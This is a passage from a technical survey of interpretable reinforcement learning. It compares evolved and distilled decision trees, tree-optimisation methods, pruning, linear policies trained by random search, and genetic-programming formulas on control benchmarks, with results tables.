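In the first problem, a fictional company decides which of 100 orders to outsource. An order earns 100 if it is on time and 50 if it is late, and outsourcing costs 30. On three sets of orders, the evolved trees earned between 7,663 and 7,713, and PPO earned between 7,691 and 7,719. None of the differences was statistically significant. One tree outsourced any order that needed more than four units of component A, a rule a manager could discuss and apply. A genetic algorithm that chose all the decisions for a set at once earned 7,807 to 7,866, but it produces a plan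 for only that set of orders and no rule for new ones.

The second problem was scheduling the production of laser-cutting machines. The table shows the days needed to finish all the orders, so lower is better. The first four datasets are artificial, and the fifth contains 345 real orders from an Italian manufacturer.

| Method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Real orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
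| Evolved tree with Q-learning | 454.8 | 439.1 | 460.9 | 489.5 | 1,737 |
| Evolved tree without Q-learning | 451.7 | 436.2 | 457.7 | 475.4 | 1,565 |
| PPO | 451.7 | 436.8 | 457.4 | 478.5 | 1,873 |
| Random search | 452.6 | 436.9 | 458.2 | 518.6 | 2,055 |
| Earliest due date first | 462 | 445 | 461 | 482 | 1,510 |

Genetti and colleagues concluded that evolved trees performed as well as opaque methods and sometimes better, which is fair for the trees without Q-learning. The trees with Q-learning did worse than PPO on all four artificial datasets and worse than random search on three of them, though usually by less than 1%. They did clearly better than PPO on the real orders.

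Q-learning made the trees worse on every scheduling dataset, unlike on LunarLander. The small budget of 5,000 simulations may partly explain this. It would cover only two and a half generations with Custode and Iacca's CartPole settings of 200 trees per generation and ten episodes per tree.

The tree for the real orders first tests the delivery date. A reader might therefore try sorting the orders by due date alone, which would finish them 13% sooner than the tree's schedule.

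### What the search costs

Multiplying the number of trees by the number of generations and the episodes per tree gives the length of a full search:

| Search | Episodes in one run |
|---|---|
| Custode and Iacca, CartPole | 100,000 (oblique) or 200,000 (orthogonal) |
| Custode and Iacca, MountainCar | 2 million (orthogonal) or 4 million (oblique) |
| Custode and Iacca, LunarLander | up to 10 million |
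| BASIL, CartPole | 5,000 |
| BASIL, MountainCar | 7,000 |
| DQN in the BASIL paper, CartPole | 360 |
| DQN in the BASIL paper, MountainCar | 460 |

The LunarLander figure is an upper limit because trees stop learning early if their scores fall. BASIL's figures reflect the five and seven generations it needed. BASIL trained in less time than DQN but used about 14 or 15 times as many episodes, which is worthwhile when a simulated episode takes a fraction of a millisecond but not on a real robot or in a slow factory simulation. Costa (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees*, made evolved trees up to 20 times faster to train for classification but couldn't get the same speed-up in reinforcement learning, where running the environment usually takes most of the time.

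Some of this effort is hard to justify on easy tasks. An oblique tree with one test for CartPole has the same form as the linear controllers that Oller and colleagues found by random guessing on CartPole-v0, an easier version of the task.

Costa also argues that Q-learned leaves can make trees larger than necessary. Two groups of states may need the same action but have very different values, for instance because one is much closer to the goal. A single leaf could cover both, but Q-learning may need two leaves to estimate the values well. Costa's method starts evolution from trees that imitate an expert, such as a trained neural network. It solved MountainCar with a seven-node tree, compared with 13 nodes for the six-test tree above.

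Results also vary enough between runs that a user would need several. On LunarLander, Custode and Iacca's ten trees had average scores between 206 and 272, and their M values ranged from 87 to 208. The user can keep the best tree, but ten runs take ten times as many episodes as one.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with at most eight features and a few discrete actions. *SMOSE* (2024), a paper on a different kind of readable policy for robot control, describes Custode and Iacca's trees as comparable to opaque methods on "a number of simple benchmarks". In the published version of their paper, Custode and Iacca (2023) added a pandemic control task and again reported competitive results. For a larger robot such as Humanoid, one oblique test would need 348 weights, so even a tree with a single test would be difficult to evolve and nearly impossible to read.

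## Decision trees trained for reward or copied from a neural network

Evolved trees need many episodes partly because a decision tree has no useful *gradient* to guide the search. In a neural network, the gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the result.

Suppose a CartPole tree pushes left if θ < 0.022 and right otherwise. When the pole is at θ = 0.05, the tree pushes right, and it would still push right if the threshold were 0.03, so the gradient of the action with respect to the threshold is zero. Once the threshold passes 0.05, the push changes to left. The choice of feature is even harder to adjust gradually, because there is no test halfway between one on the pole's angle and one on the cart's velocity. A change near the top of the tree can also send states into branches whose tests suit different states.

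One way around the problem is to train a neural network first, then fit a tree to its choices. Another is to use gradients to compute better action probabilities, then build a tree that produces them. Both methods use a network only during training.

### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which turns a trained network into a decision tree. The obvious approach would be to record the network's episodes and fit a tree to them. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead it into states the network never visited. VIPER deals with this by borrowing a procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation):

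1. Run the teacher for some episodes and record its action in each state.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree, and record what the teacher would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Fit a new tree to all the records so far, and repeat from step 3.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best of the trees.

VIPER's own contribution is to give each state s the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from that state and min Q(s, a) is the return it expects after the worst action. These two CartPole states have invented values:

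| Situation | Q for left | Q for right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole almost upright | 95 | 94 | 1 |
| Pole about to fall left | 60 | 5 | 55 |

Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the records in proportion to these weights. The second state then appears about 55 times as often as the first, so the tree is more likely to choose the right action there.

With two actions, the weight equals the return lost by choosing the wrong one, but with more actions it can overstate that loss. If three actions have values of 80, 79 and 10, the weight is 70, even if the tree's only likely mistake is to take the second action instead of the first, which would lose 1. Some teachers, such as PPO networks, have no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then depends on how strongly the teacher prefers one action, which only indirectly indicates how much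 return a mistake would lose.

Bastani and colleagues used the example of a corridor to show why agreement with the teacher can be a poor goal. The teacher walks left and, near the end, steps down to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left earns nothing because it misses that step, even though it agrees with the teacher in every other state. Always going right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but leads to a reward nearly as large at the other end.

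The weights made the trees much smaller on Atari Pong, where the agent received seven numbers describing the ball and its paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score of 21, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

The benefit was much smaller in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), which used trees no more than eight levels deep. On CartPole-v1, VIPER scored 480 and a simplified version without the weights scored 476. On LunarLander, VIPER did slightly worse than the simplified version, scoring −169 against −150.

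### Proofs about a tree's behaviour

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree takes the same action throughout each leaf's region, so a programmer can express the policy as a set of linear inequalities and add the physics of the task. A program called a solver then searches for a case that breaks a required property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every state the inequalities cover.

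In a simplified version of Pong, a ball bounces around a box and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test episodes. To prove that the tree would never lose, Bastani and colleagues tried to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument would then apply to the next 40 steps, and so on forever.

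The solver found a counterexample that had not come up in fifty perfect episodes. If the ball starts near the edge, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the problem, as did making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved that the agent never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

Other proofs covered less. For a cart-pole tree with a single test, the solver used a linear approximation of the physics to show that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. Another proof used a more accurate approximation to show that a second cart-pole tree, which had a different teacher and linear formulas in its leaves, returns to balance from any state in which all four features are within 0.03 of zero.

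Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong, so they could only measure how far the inputs could change without changing the action. This measurement took less than three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, a specialised tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

A tree that a computer can check quickly may still be far too large for a person to read. VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah scored 4,014, close to its teacher's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes.

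### One iteration of DTPO

Vos and Verwer designed DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization) to train a tree without a teacher. It resembles PPO, but a tree replaces the policy network. A neural network still estimates the value of each state during training.

While DTPO is learning, each leaf holds a probability for every action. The first tree is a single leaf with equal probabilities. In each iteration, the agent plays 10,000 steps, and the value network helps estimate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than expected.

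DTPO then calculates a target for every step. If the agent took an action that had probability p and its advantage was A, the new score for that action is

log p + η(1 − p)A

and the new score for any other action, with probability q, is

log q − ηqA

The learning rate η was 1 in the main experiments. DTPO turns the scores back into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if p = 0.5 and A = 1, the scores for two actions are −0.19 and −1.19, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27.

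Here are four invented steps from the first iteration on CartPole, when both pushes have a probability of 0.5:

| Pole's angular speed | Push | Advantage | Target probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | left | 1 | 0.73 |
| −0.2 | right | −1 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | left | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | right | 1 | 0.27 |

Next, DTPO fits a new regression tree, which predicts numbers, to the states and their targets. With these four steps, the tree would test whether the angular speed is below zero and store 0.73 in one leaf and 0.27 in the other. The fitting algorithm chooses the tests by trying different ones, so no gradient has to pass through the tree. If pushing left again proves better than expected when the pole swings left, the next target there is about 0.82.

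DTPO discards the new tree if it doesn't improve the objective. It then updates the value network. Every ten iterations, it tests a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. After 1,500 iterations, or 15 million steps, it returns the best copy, which runs without the value network.

DTPO builds a new tree each time, so it can correct a bad first test, which methods that only add branches cannot do. But the new tree learns about earlier experience only through the old tree's probabilities in the current batch. If the batch contains few examples of some situation, the new tree may lose what the old one had learned about it, so DTPO needs large batches.

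### Trees with 16 leaves against neural networks

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER, DQN and PPO on 17 tasks. They limited the trees to 16 leaves and trained each method three times. VIPER copied the DQN networks. The table gives average returns and standard errors for the four control tasks and averages for three of the others:

| Task | DTPO tree | VIPER tree | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
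| CartPole-v1 | 493.75 ± 6.24 | 367.10 ± 121.11 | 305.57 ± 112.01 | 492.62 ± 4.38 |
| Acrobot | −85.39 ± 0.87 | −87.24 ± 5.00 | −65.76 ± 1.62 | −79.17 ± 1.47 |
| Pendulum, two torques | −628.49 ± 8.27 | −207.49 ± 56.20 | −153.76 ± 3.66 | −149.29 ± 1.13 |
| CartPole swing-up | 413.62 ± 52.34 | 444.02 ± 18.43 | 599.08 ± 103.99 | 517.10 ± 170.67 |
| 3D navigation | 49.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 53.20 |
| Tiger and antelope | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
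| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

In CartPole swing-up, the pole starts hanging down. In the last three tasks, the agent crosses a grid in which it may disappear, hunts an antelope, or crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole.

DTPO and PPO are tied on CartPole. Vos and Verwer list it as a task where a tree outperformed the networks, but DTPO's lead over PPO is about one step, well within the errors. On Acrobot, both trees need about 20 more steps than DQN but still pass the threshold of −100.

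DTPO failed on Pendulum, where it scored about the same as the best small network that Oller and colleagues found by random guessing. VIPER's trees did much better with the same limit of 16 leaves, so good trees of that size exist and DTPO must have failed to find them.

VIPER's performance depends heavily on its teacher's. DQN learned nothing useful in 3D navigation, and neither did the trees that copied it. VIPER also scored low on CartPole, where DQN's average was weak. DTPO tends to do well where PPO does. VIPER had the higher average on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on the other seven, so it makes sense to try both.

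### How many leaves a task needs

In a separate experiment, Vos and Verwer varied the size limit, gave DTPO larger batches and took the best of six runs. Four leaves were nearly enough for CartPole and 16 for Pendulum. For CartPole swing-up, their text gives 64 leaves, but a figure caption gives at least 128. These results show what trees of each size can do, but a single training run may well do worse.

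Even for a tree with four leaves, a summary in words can leave out the part that makes the policy work. Vos and Verwer say the four-leaf CartPole tree pushes towards the side the pole is on, whichever way the pole is turning, and they treat the two halves of the tree as almost the same. But a policy that looked only at which side the pole was on would not damp its swing, so the small difference between the halves probably matters.

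Parts of a larger tree for CartPole swing-up are readable. When the cart is far to the left, the tree moves it back to the right unless the pole is about to fall left. The branch for the far right mirrors this, although the training did not require symmetry. Vos and Verwer did not analyse the branch for the middle of the track, where the agent swings the pole up and balances it.

### Soft trees and SYMPOL

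Another way to get a gradient is to use a *soft tree*, in which each test takes a weighted sum of several features and sends the state down both branches with different probabilities. The output is a weighted mixture of all the leaves. The usual methods for training neural networks work on soft trees, but soft trees are difficult to read, so designers often convert them after training into hard trees with one feature per test.

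The conversion can ruin the policy. Marton and colleagues show a soft CartPole tree whose first test depends on

−1.14x − 0.30v + 0.94θ + 0.11θ̇ + 0.99

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity. If the conversion kept only the feature with the largest weight, the test would depend on the cart's position and ignore the pole's angle, which has nearly as much influence in the soft tree.

Marton and colleagues designed SYMPOL, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, to avoid this step. It trains a hard tree throughout. Suppose a test checks whether θ̇ is above −0.8 and the current value is −0.3. SYMPOL puts the difference of 0.5 through a smooth function that gives 0.62, then rounds the result to 1, which means yes. To compute the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth function. Similarly, it chooses the feature with the highest score for each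 test but lets the gradient adjust all the scores.

The gradient is only approximate, and a change at the top of the tree can still disrupt all the splits below it. SYMPOL therefore collects more steps before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times as many as at the start. Like DTPO, it uses a neural network to estimate values during training.

The scores below are averages over five training runs with five test episodes each. The copied trees are up to five levels deep.

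| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree made hard | Tree copied from a network | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1 | 500 | 128 | 446 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −97 | −80 | −72 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −1,251 | −323 | −191 |
| MountainCar, continuous | −4 | −10 | 97 | 94 | 95 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | −197 | −57 | 241 |

Converting the soft tree reduced its CartPole score from 500 to 128 and its Pendulum score from −310 to −1,343. SYMPOL avoids these losses because it deploys the same tree it trains. After Marton and colleagues removed redundant branches, its trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with about 60 for the copied trees.

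SYMPOL still falls far short of the neural network on LunarLander. Custode and Iacca's evolved trees solved that task only with tests that combined eight features. Tests on a single feature may suit the task poorly because speed, height and tilt matter together.

The copied tree's Pendulum score of −1,251 is much worse than the −207.49 that VIPER's trees averaged in Vos and Verwer's experiment. One reason may be that Vos and Verwer's agents chose between two torques, while Marton and colleagues allowed a continuous range. If a leaf covers some states where the teacher pushes hard left and others where it pushes hard right, averaging the torques gives a weak push that is wrong for both groups of states.

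SYMPOL did better on small grid worlds, where a test in the tree can check whether a particular square contains a wall or lava. In one of them, it scored 0.953 and the neural network 0.760. In another, the agent reliably got past some lava to a goal that was always in the same corner. Marton and colleagues could see from the tree, though not from the score, that the agent had little more than rules for keeping an empty square on its left and not stepping into lava. When they moved the lava and the goal, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and it learned to find the goal.

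The other policies they tried had the same fault, and testing any of them with a moved goal would have exposed it. The tree made the fault visible before anyone thought of that test. But the people who noticed it had designed the method, so the example doesn't show how often other readers would notice such a fault.

Conversion can leave a simple tree. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), engineers added a penalty on large weights while training a soft tree for bridge maintenance. After conversion and pruning, one test remained, based on the weighted proportions of a bridge component in different states of repair. The paper notes that an agency could add its own rule above that test, such as rehabilitating the component whenever more than 10% of it is in the fourth condition category.

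### Searching for the best possible tree

None of these methods can show that its tree is the best possible for its size. OMDT, introduced in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023), can do so, but it needs a complete model of the task that lists every state and gives the reward and probability of every transition.

OMDT turns the search into an optimisation problem. For each state s and action a, a variable x(s, a) represents how often the agent takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. OMDT maximises

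the sum of x(s, a) × R(s, a)

where R is the expected reward. One set of constraints makes the visits consistent with the model: an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Another set describes the tree, with one feature and threshold per test and one action per leaf. A final set forces x(s, a) to zero unless the tree takes action a in state s.

A commercial solver then searches for better trees while lowering its upper limit on what any tree could achieve. When the best tree it has found reaches that limit, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal for its size.

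Vos and Verwer ran OMDT on 13 tasks with 16 to 2,424 states. They limited the trees to three levels, which allows seven tests and eight leaves. Within two hours, OMDT proved its tree optimal for that size on seven tasks, and on eight its trees performed nearly as well as the best policy of any size. In a three-dimensional navigation task, a seven-test tree did as well as a 68-test tree that copied the optimal policy exactly.

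The number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty. The solver took about seven minutes on blackjack, which has 533 states, but couldn't finish the 12 × 12 frozen lake, which has 144 states, in two hours.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into smaller steps. It calculates the value of every state under the current tree, searches for a tree that chooses the best next actions according to those values, and repeats. The search branches only on the tree's tests and leaves, not on a separate set of choices for each state.

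The nine test problems had between 256 and 7,958 states, again with trees of three levels. Each method had an hour. The scores below run from 0 for random actions to 1 for the best policy of any size:

| Problem | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT starting from an OMDT tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| firewire | 4,093 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| wlan1 | 6,825 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
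| csma_2_4 | 7,958 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The last three are models of communication protocols. In firewire, SPOT greatly improved on OMDT, but only when it started from a tree made by OMDT. SPOT could process the largest problem, which had a size of 7,958, but no method did meaningfully better than random actions on it. Results were much better on other problems nearly as large.

SPOT also has a weaker guarantee than OMDT. Xiong and colleagues proved that SPOT reaches the best policy if a tree of the permitted size can represent that policy, but readable trees are often too small to do so. In the experiments, SPOT ran for at most five minutes per step and left about half of the tree unchanged in each step.

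A third exact method can handle many more states when a simple tree is enough. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) tested it on models with about a million states in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*. In one of these models, the best policy needed no tests. It took the same action wherever that action was available and chose randomly elsewhere.

None of these methods applies directly to CartPole, because its state is continuous. Using them would first require dividing the range of possible states into cells and estimating the probability of moving between them.

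### When copying an expert wastes a small tree

Exact search also shows what a tree loses by copying. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a slippery maze in which the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, but a tree needs four levels to represent it. The best two-level tree takes 13.3 steps, only 4% more, because its few poor moves are in a corner it mostly avoids. A two-level tree trained to copy the 12.8-step policy would be trained to match a policy it cannot represent.

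On the 12 × 12 frozen lake, Vos and Verwer found that VIPER's eight-leaf trees scored 0.19 on the scale from random to optimal, compared with 0.68 for OMDT. VIPER had used some of the leaves to copy the teacher's moves on the right side of the lake, where the teacher often went but the tree never did. This left the tree with too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left, where it spent its time. Running the tree during training doesn't fully solve this problem, because VIPER also keeps the records from the teacher's episodes.

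The waste matters less in a larger tree. In the DTPO comparison, which allowed trees up to 16 leaves, VIPER scored 0.62 on the same lake and its DQN teacher scored 0.64. The two experiments used different teachers and scoring, but the larger tree could clearly copy nearly everything it needed to.

Some of VIPER's losses come instead from its tree-fitting algorithm, which chooses one test at a time based on immediate improvement. In a task called XOR, the correct action depends on two features together, and testing either one alone doesn't help, so the algorithm has little to guide its first choice. VIPER scored 0.34, while OMDT found a perfect tree of the same depth, which shows that a small tree could represent an optimal policy.

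*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) changes the task so that the agent must test the state against thresholds before it acts, and the sequence of tests forms a tree. A neural network can learn this new task from reward, without an expert to copy. However, the agent has to learn which tests to run as well as how to act, and Marton and colleagues consider the method limited to very simple tasks.

### Pruning a large tree

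A designer can also start with a large copy and cut it down. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied publicly available networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. These are the average returns before any pruning:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1 | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
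| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost little return on the small tasks but about half on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree kept 96% of its teacher's return, but it was several times larger and its teacher scored less than half as much. A mediocre policy may be easier to copy into a tree than a good one.

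Ringer and Tokic tried three ways of pruning. The first limits the tree's depth. The second removes tests once most of the states that reach them call for the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, removes the nodes the agent visits least. It runs the policy after every cut and undoes the cut if the return falls too far, because a rarely used branch may be the one that prevents a crash. VIPER's weights address the same problem while the tree is being built.

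For LunarLander with continuous engine power, the third method gave these results, with standard deviations:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 120 | 154.6 ± 146.3 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |

The 32-leaf tree passes the threshold of 200 with 3% of the original leaves. Removing one more leaf lowers the score by 38 points, and the 120-leaf tree scores lower than both of these smaller trees. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that fit the training data too closely. The differences could also be due to chance, since scores on individual episodes vary by about 100 points. Testing the 32-leaf tree on new episodes would show whether it is really that good.

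Andriushchenko and colleagues had a firmer basis for their pruning because they knew the full model. They started with a 236-test tree for a problem with 1.5 million states and replaced its branches one at a time with smaller ones. The final tree had 22 tests and lost less than 1% of the optimal performance. On another problem, the same procedure only reduced the tree from 841 tests to 452.

Ringer and Tokic measured readability by counting leaves and did not test their trees on people. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear tests might be easier to follow than a smaller one.

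### Trees that act and trees that describe

All the scores so far are for trees that choose the actions themselves. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is only a *surrogate*, a post-hoc explanation that may describe the agent incorrectly.

In the toy version of Pong, for example, the solver found a fault in VIPER's tree that was absent from the network the tree had copied. Someone using the tree as a surrogate would have wrongly attributed that fault to the network. The later proof that the repaired tree never loses doesn't cover the network either, and Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

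High agreement with the network doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will perform well. If a surrogate matches the network in 99% of states and its errors are spread evenly, the two will disagree about five times in a 500-step episode, and fewer than one episode in 100 will have no disagreements. A single wrong move can lose the whole reward, as in the corridor example.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees to networks that play Atari games. The trees take as input 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the image, rather than the positions of objects on the screen. Even if one of these trees chose the agent's actions, the agent would still need a network. A test on one of these numbers also has no obvious meaning. To make the trees easier to understand, Qian and colleagues had a language model describe them in words, which adds a second post-hoc explanation to the first,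 the tree itself.

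## Linear maps, formulas and short programs as policies

A decision tree usually assigns the same action to every state in a region. This works well when the agent chooses between two pushes, but a robot's joint torques have to change smoothly as it moves. A formula can compute each torque from the state. The simplest such formula is a *linear map*, which sets each torque to a weighted sum of all the numbers in the state.

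*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) introduces Augmented Random Search (ARS), which trained linear maps to control six MuJoCo robots without using a neural network at any stage.

### How Augmented Random Search finds the weights

The weights form a matrix M with one row per torque and one column per number in the state. M starts at zero, and ARS repeats four steps:

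1. Draw N random matrices δ of the same shape as M.
2. For each δ, run one episode with the weights M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small constant.
3. Keep the b matrices whose better episode earned the most.
4. Add to M

(α / bσ) × the sum of (r₊ − r₋)δ

Here r₊ and r₋ are the returns of the two episodes, α sets the step size, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns.

Suppose a policy has a single weight of 0.5, with ν = 0.1, α = 0.02 and two random directions:

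| δ | Weights tried | Returns | (r₊ − r₋)δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 300 and 200 | 120 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 240 and 260 | 10 |

In both pairs of episodes, the larger weight earned the higher return. The standard deviation of the four returns is about 36, so ARS raises the weight by 0.02 / (2 × 36) × 130 ≈ 0.036, to 0.536. ARS uses only the total reward from each episode, whereas DQN and PPO estimate which actions in an episode helped.

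Dividing by σ stops the steps from growing during training. Once a Humanoid policy scores well, a small change in its weights can make the robot fall early, so the returns vary much more. Without the division, the steps at iteration 300 would be about a thousand times larger than at the start. ARS also rescales each number in the state by its running mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, a number that ranges from 90 to 100 would affect the torques far more than one between −1 and 1. Mania and colleagues could not train Humanoid without this rescaling.

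Four of the robots receive a survival bonus at every step until they fall. Humanoid's bonus is 5 points, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points, and ARS tended to produce policies that did just that. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it when they measured the scores.

### Scores against deep reinforcement learning

The table compares ARS with PPO and SAC after equal amounts of training. The scores for PPO and SAC are approximate because Mania and colleagues took them from published graphs.

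| Robot | Training steps | ARS | Deep method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | PPO, 2,300 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | PPO, 1,900 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | PPO, 3,500 |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | SAC, 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | SAC, 3,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | SAC, 2,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | SAC, 11,500 |

ARS won four of the seven comparisons, but on HalfCheetah it scored less than half as much as SAC. The best linear policies from all runs and settings scored 11,389 on Walker2d and 11,600 on Humanoid, higher than any result Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. Good linear policies therefore exist for these robots, but a single training run may not produce one. With 100 random seeds per robot, about 70% of runs succeeded on five of the six robots, but only 20% did on Walker2d. Some Humanoid policies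 hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

Deep methods have improved since 2018, and comparing linear policies with current ones requires combining results from separate experiments. The public networks that Ringer and Tokic copied into trees scored 8,898 on HalfCheetah and 3,917 on Walker2d. The best linear policies scored 6,722 and 11,389, though on older versions of the tasks and after a wide search over settings. Linear policies clearly score lower on HalfCheetah, but the evidence on the other robots is too mixed to say which approach is better. Learning from demonstrations seems to be harder for linear policies. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), linear policies that imitated an expert did reasonably well on several robots but were not competitive on Ant and Humanoid within a reasonable training time.

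### A simple form with 6,392 weights

The version of Humanoid in these experiments has 376 numbers in its state and 17 torques, so its linear policy has 376 × 17 = 6,392 weights. The linear policy for Hopper has 33 weights, and those for HalfCheetah and Walker2d have 102 each. The Humanoid policy is larger than the 4,610-weight network that PPO typically uses for CartPole.

The policy is hardly simulatable in Lipton's sense. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than an hour to compute one torque and about 18 hours to compute all 17 for a single step of an episode that can last 1,000 steps.

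A linear policy trained with augmented random search (ARS) is more decomposable than a network, because each weight always has the same meaning. If a weight is 0.3 and its input rises by 2, the torque rises by 0.6 whatever the other inputs are, until the torque reaches the motor's limit. But a walking robot's inputs change together. Bending a knee also changes the joint's speed and the height of the body, and each of these changes affects all 17 torques. ARS doesn't penalize the number of weights the policy uses, so training does nothing to reduce them to a short list of important ones.

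### Evolving short formulas

One can also search for formulas that use only a few inputs. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) describes such a search, intended for industrial plants such as gas turbines. Operators of these plants have plenty of recorded data but can't let a learning agent experiment on the machine.

The method therefore learns a *world model*, a simulator built from recorded data. For mountain car and cart-pole, Hein and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of random actions and trained small neural networks to predict how each number in the state would change. The formulas belong to the group of policies that use a neural network only during training, although they are not trained to copy a teacher network.

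*Genetic programming* then evolves the formulas. It represents each one as a tree with variables and numbers at the ends of the branches and operations where branches join. The tree for 3θ + θ̇ has a plus sign at the top, with θ̇ on one side and 3 × θ on the other. To make a new generation, the algorithm swaps branches between successful formulas, adjusts their constants slightly and adds new random formulas. It also simplifies some formulas, for example by replacing 2 + 3 with 5. A formula's fitness is its average return in the world model.

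Hein and colleagues gave each formula a complexity score. Every variable, number, addition, subtraction and multiplication counts 1, a division counts 2, and an "if" counts 5, so 3θ + θ̇ has a complexity of 5. The program returns the best formula it found at each level of complexity, so an engineer can decide whether better performance is worth a longer formula.

The third test was the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant in which the agent adjusts three controls to keep down both wear and the use of resources. The agent sees only part of the plant's state, so its policy can use six measurements from each of the last 30 steps, or 180 numbers. The table gives penalties in the world model, where lower is better:

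| Task | Complexity of the network policy | Penalty of the network policy | Penalty of the evolved formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1,581 | 41.0 | 41.8, from complexity 5 |
| Cart-pole | 2,471 | 27.1 | 27.5 or less, from complexity 13 |
| Industrial benchmark | 43,617 | 165.5 | usually higher, slightly lower in one run |

Even the mountain car formula with a complexity of 1 always reached the top. It sets the force equal to the car's velocity, which is nearly the same strategy as the one implicit in BASIL's five rules.

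The ranking changed when Hein and colleagues tested the policies on the real tasks instead of the world model. On cart-pole and the industrial benchmark, typical formulas with a complexity of 11 or more did better than the network. The network had apparently learned to exploit errors in the world model, which short formulas are less able to do. A readable policy can therefore outperform a neural network when the training simulator is inaccurate, as it often is in industry.

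On cart-pole, the ten runs also matched in which variables they used and in the ratios between the weights, which is some reason to think that these ratios reflect the task. The formulas for the industrial benchmark are harder to read because they mix measurements from different times and use rescaled inputs. For example, a load of 100 becomes (100 − 55) / 28.72 ≈ 1.57.

### Copying a network into a formula

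Hein and colleagues also evolved formulas to match a trained network's actions, which they recorded in 70,000 states, or 100,000 for the industrial benchmark. They used populations ten times as large as in their main experiments.

On mountain car, the copies were almost as good as the formulas evolved for return. On cart-pole, they were worse at almost every level of complexity and varied more between runs. On the industrial benchmark, they performed very poorly.

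The fitting error weights every state equally, even though the action matters much more in a few of them. VIPER's weights address this problem in trees. The industrial benchmark makes it worse because each action adjusts a control's setting instead of replacing it, so errors can add up. An action of 1, the largest possible, moves the gain control by 10 units on a scale from 0 to 100. A copy whose action is always 0.1 too high would move gain an extra unit at every step and could cross the whole scale in 100 steps, unless the formula reacted to the drift.

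The recorded states also came only from the network's own episodes. DAgger, which VIPER uses, avoids this limitation and might have helped, so the experiment is stronger evidence against plain imitation than against imitation in general.

### Programs made of single instructions

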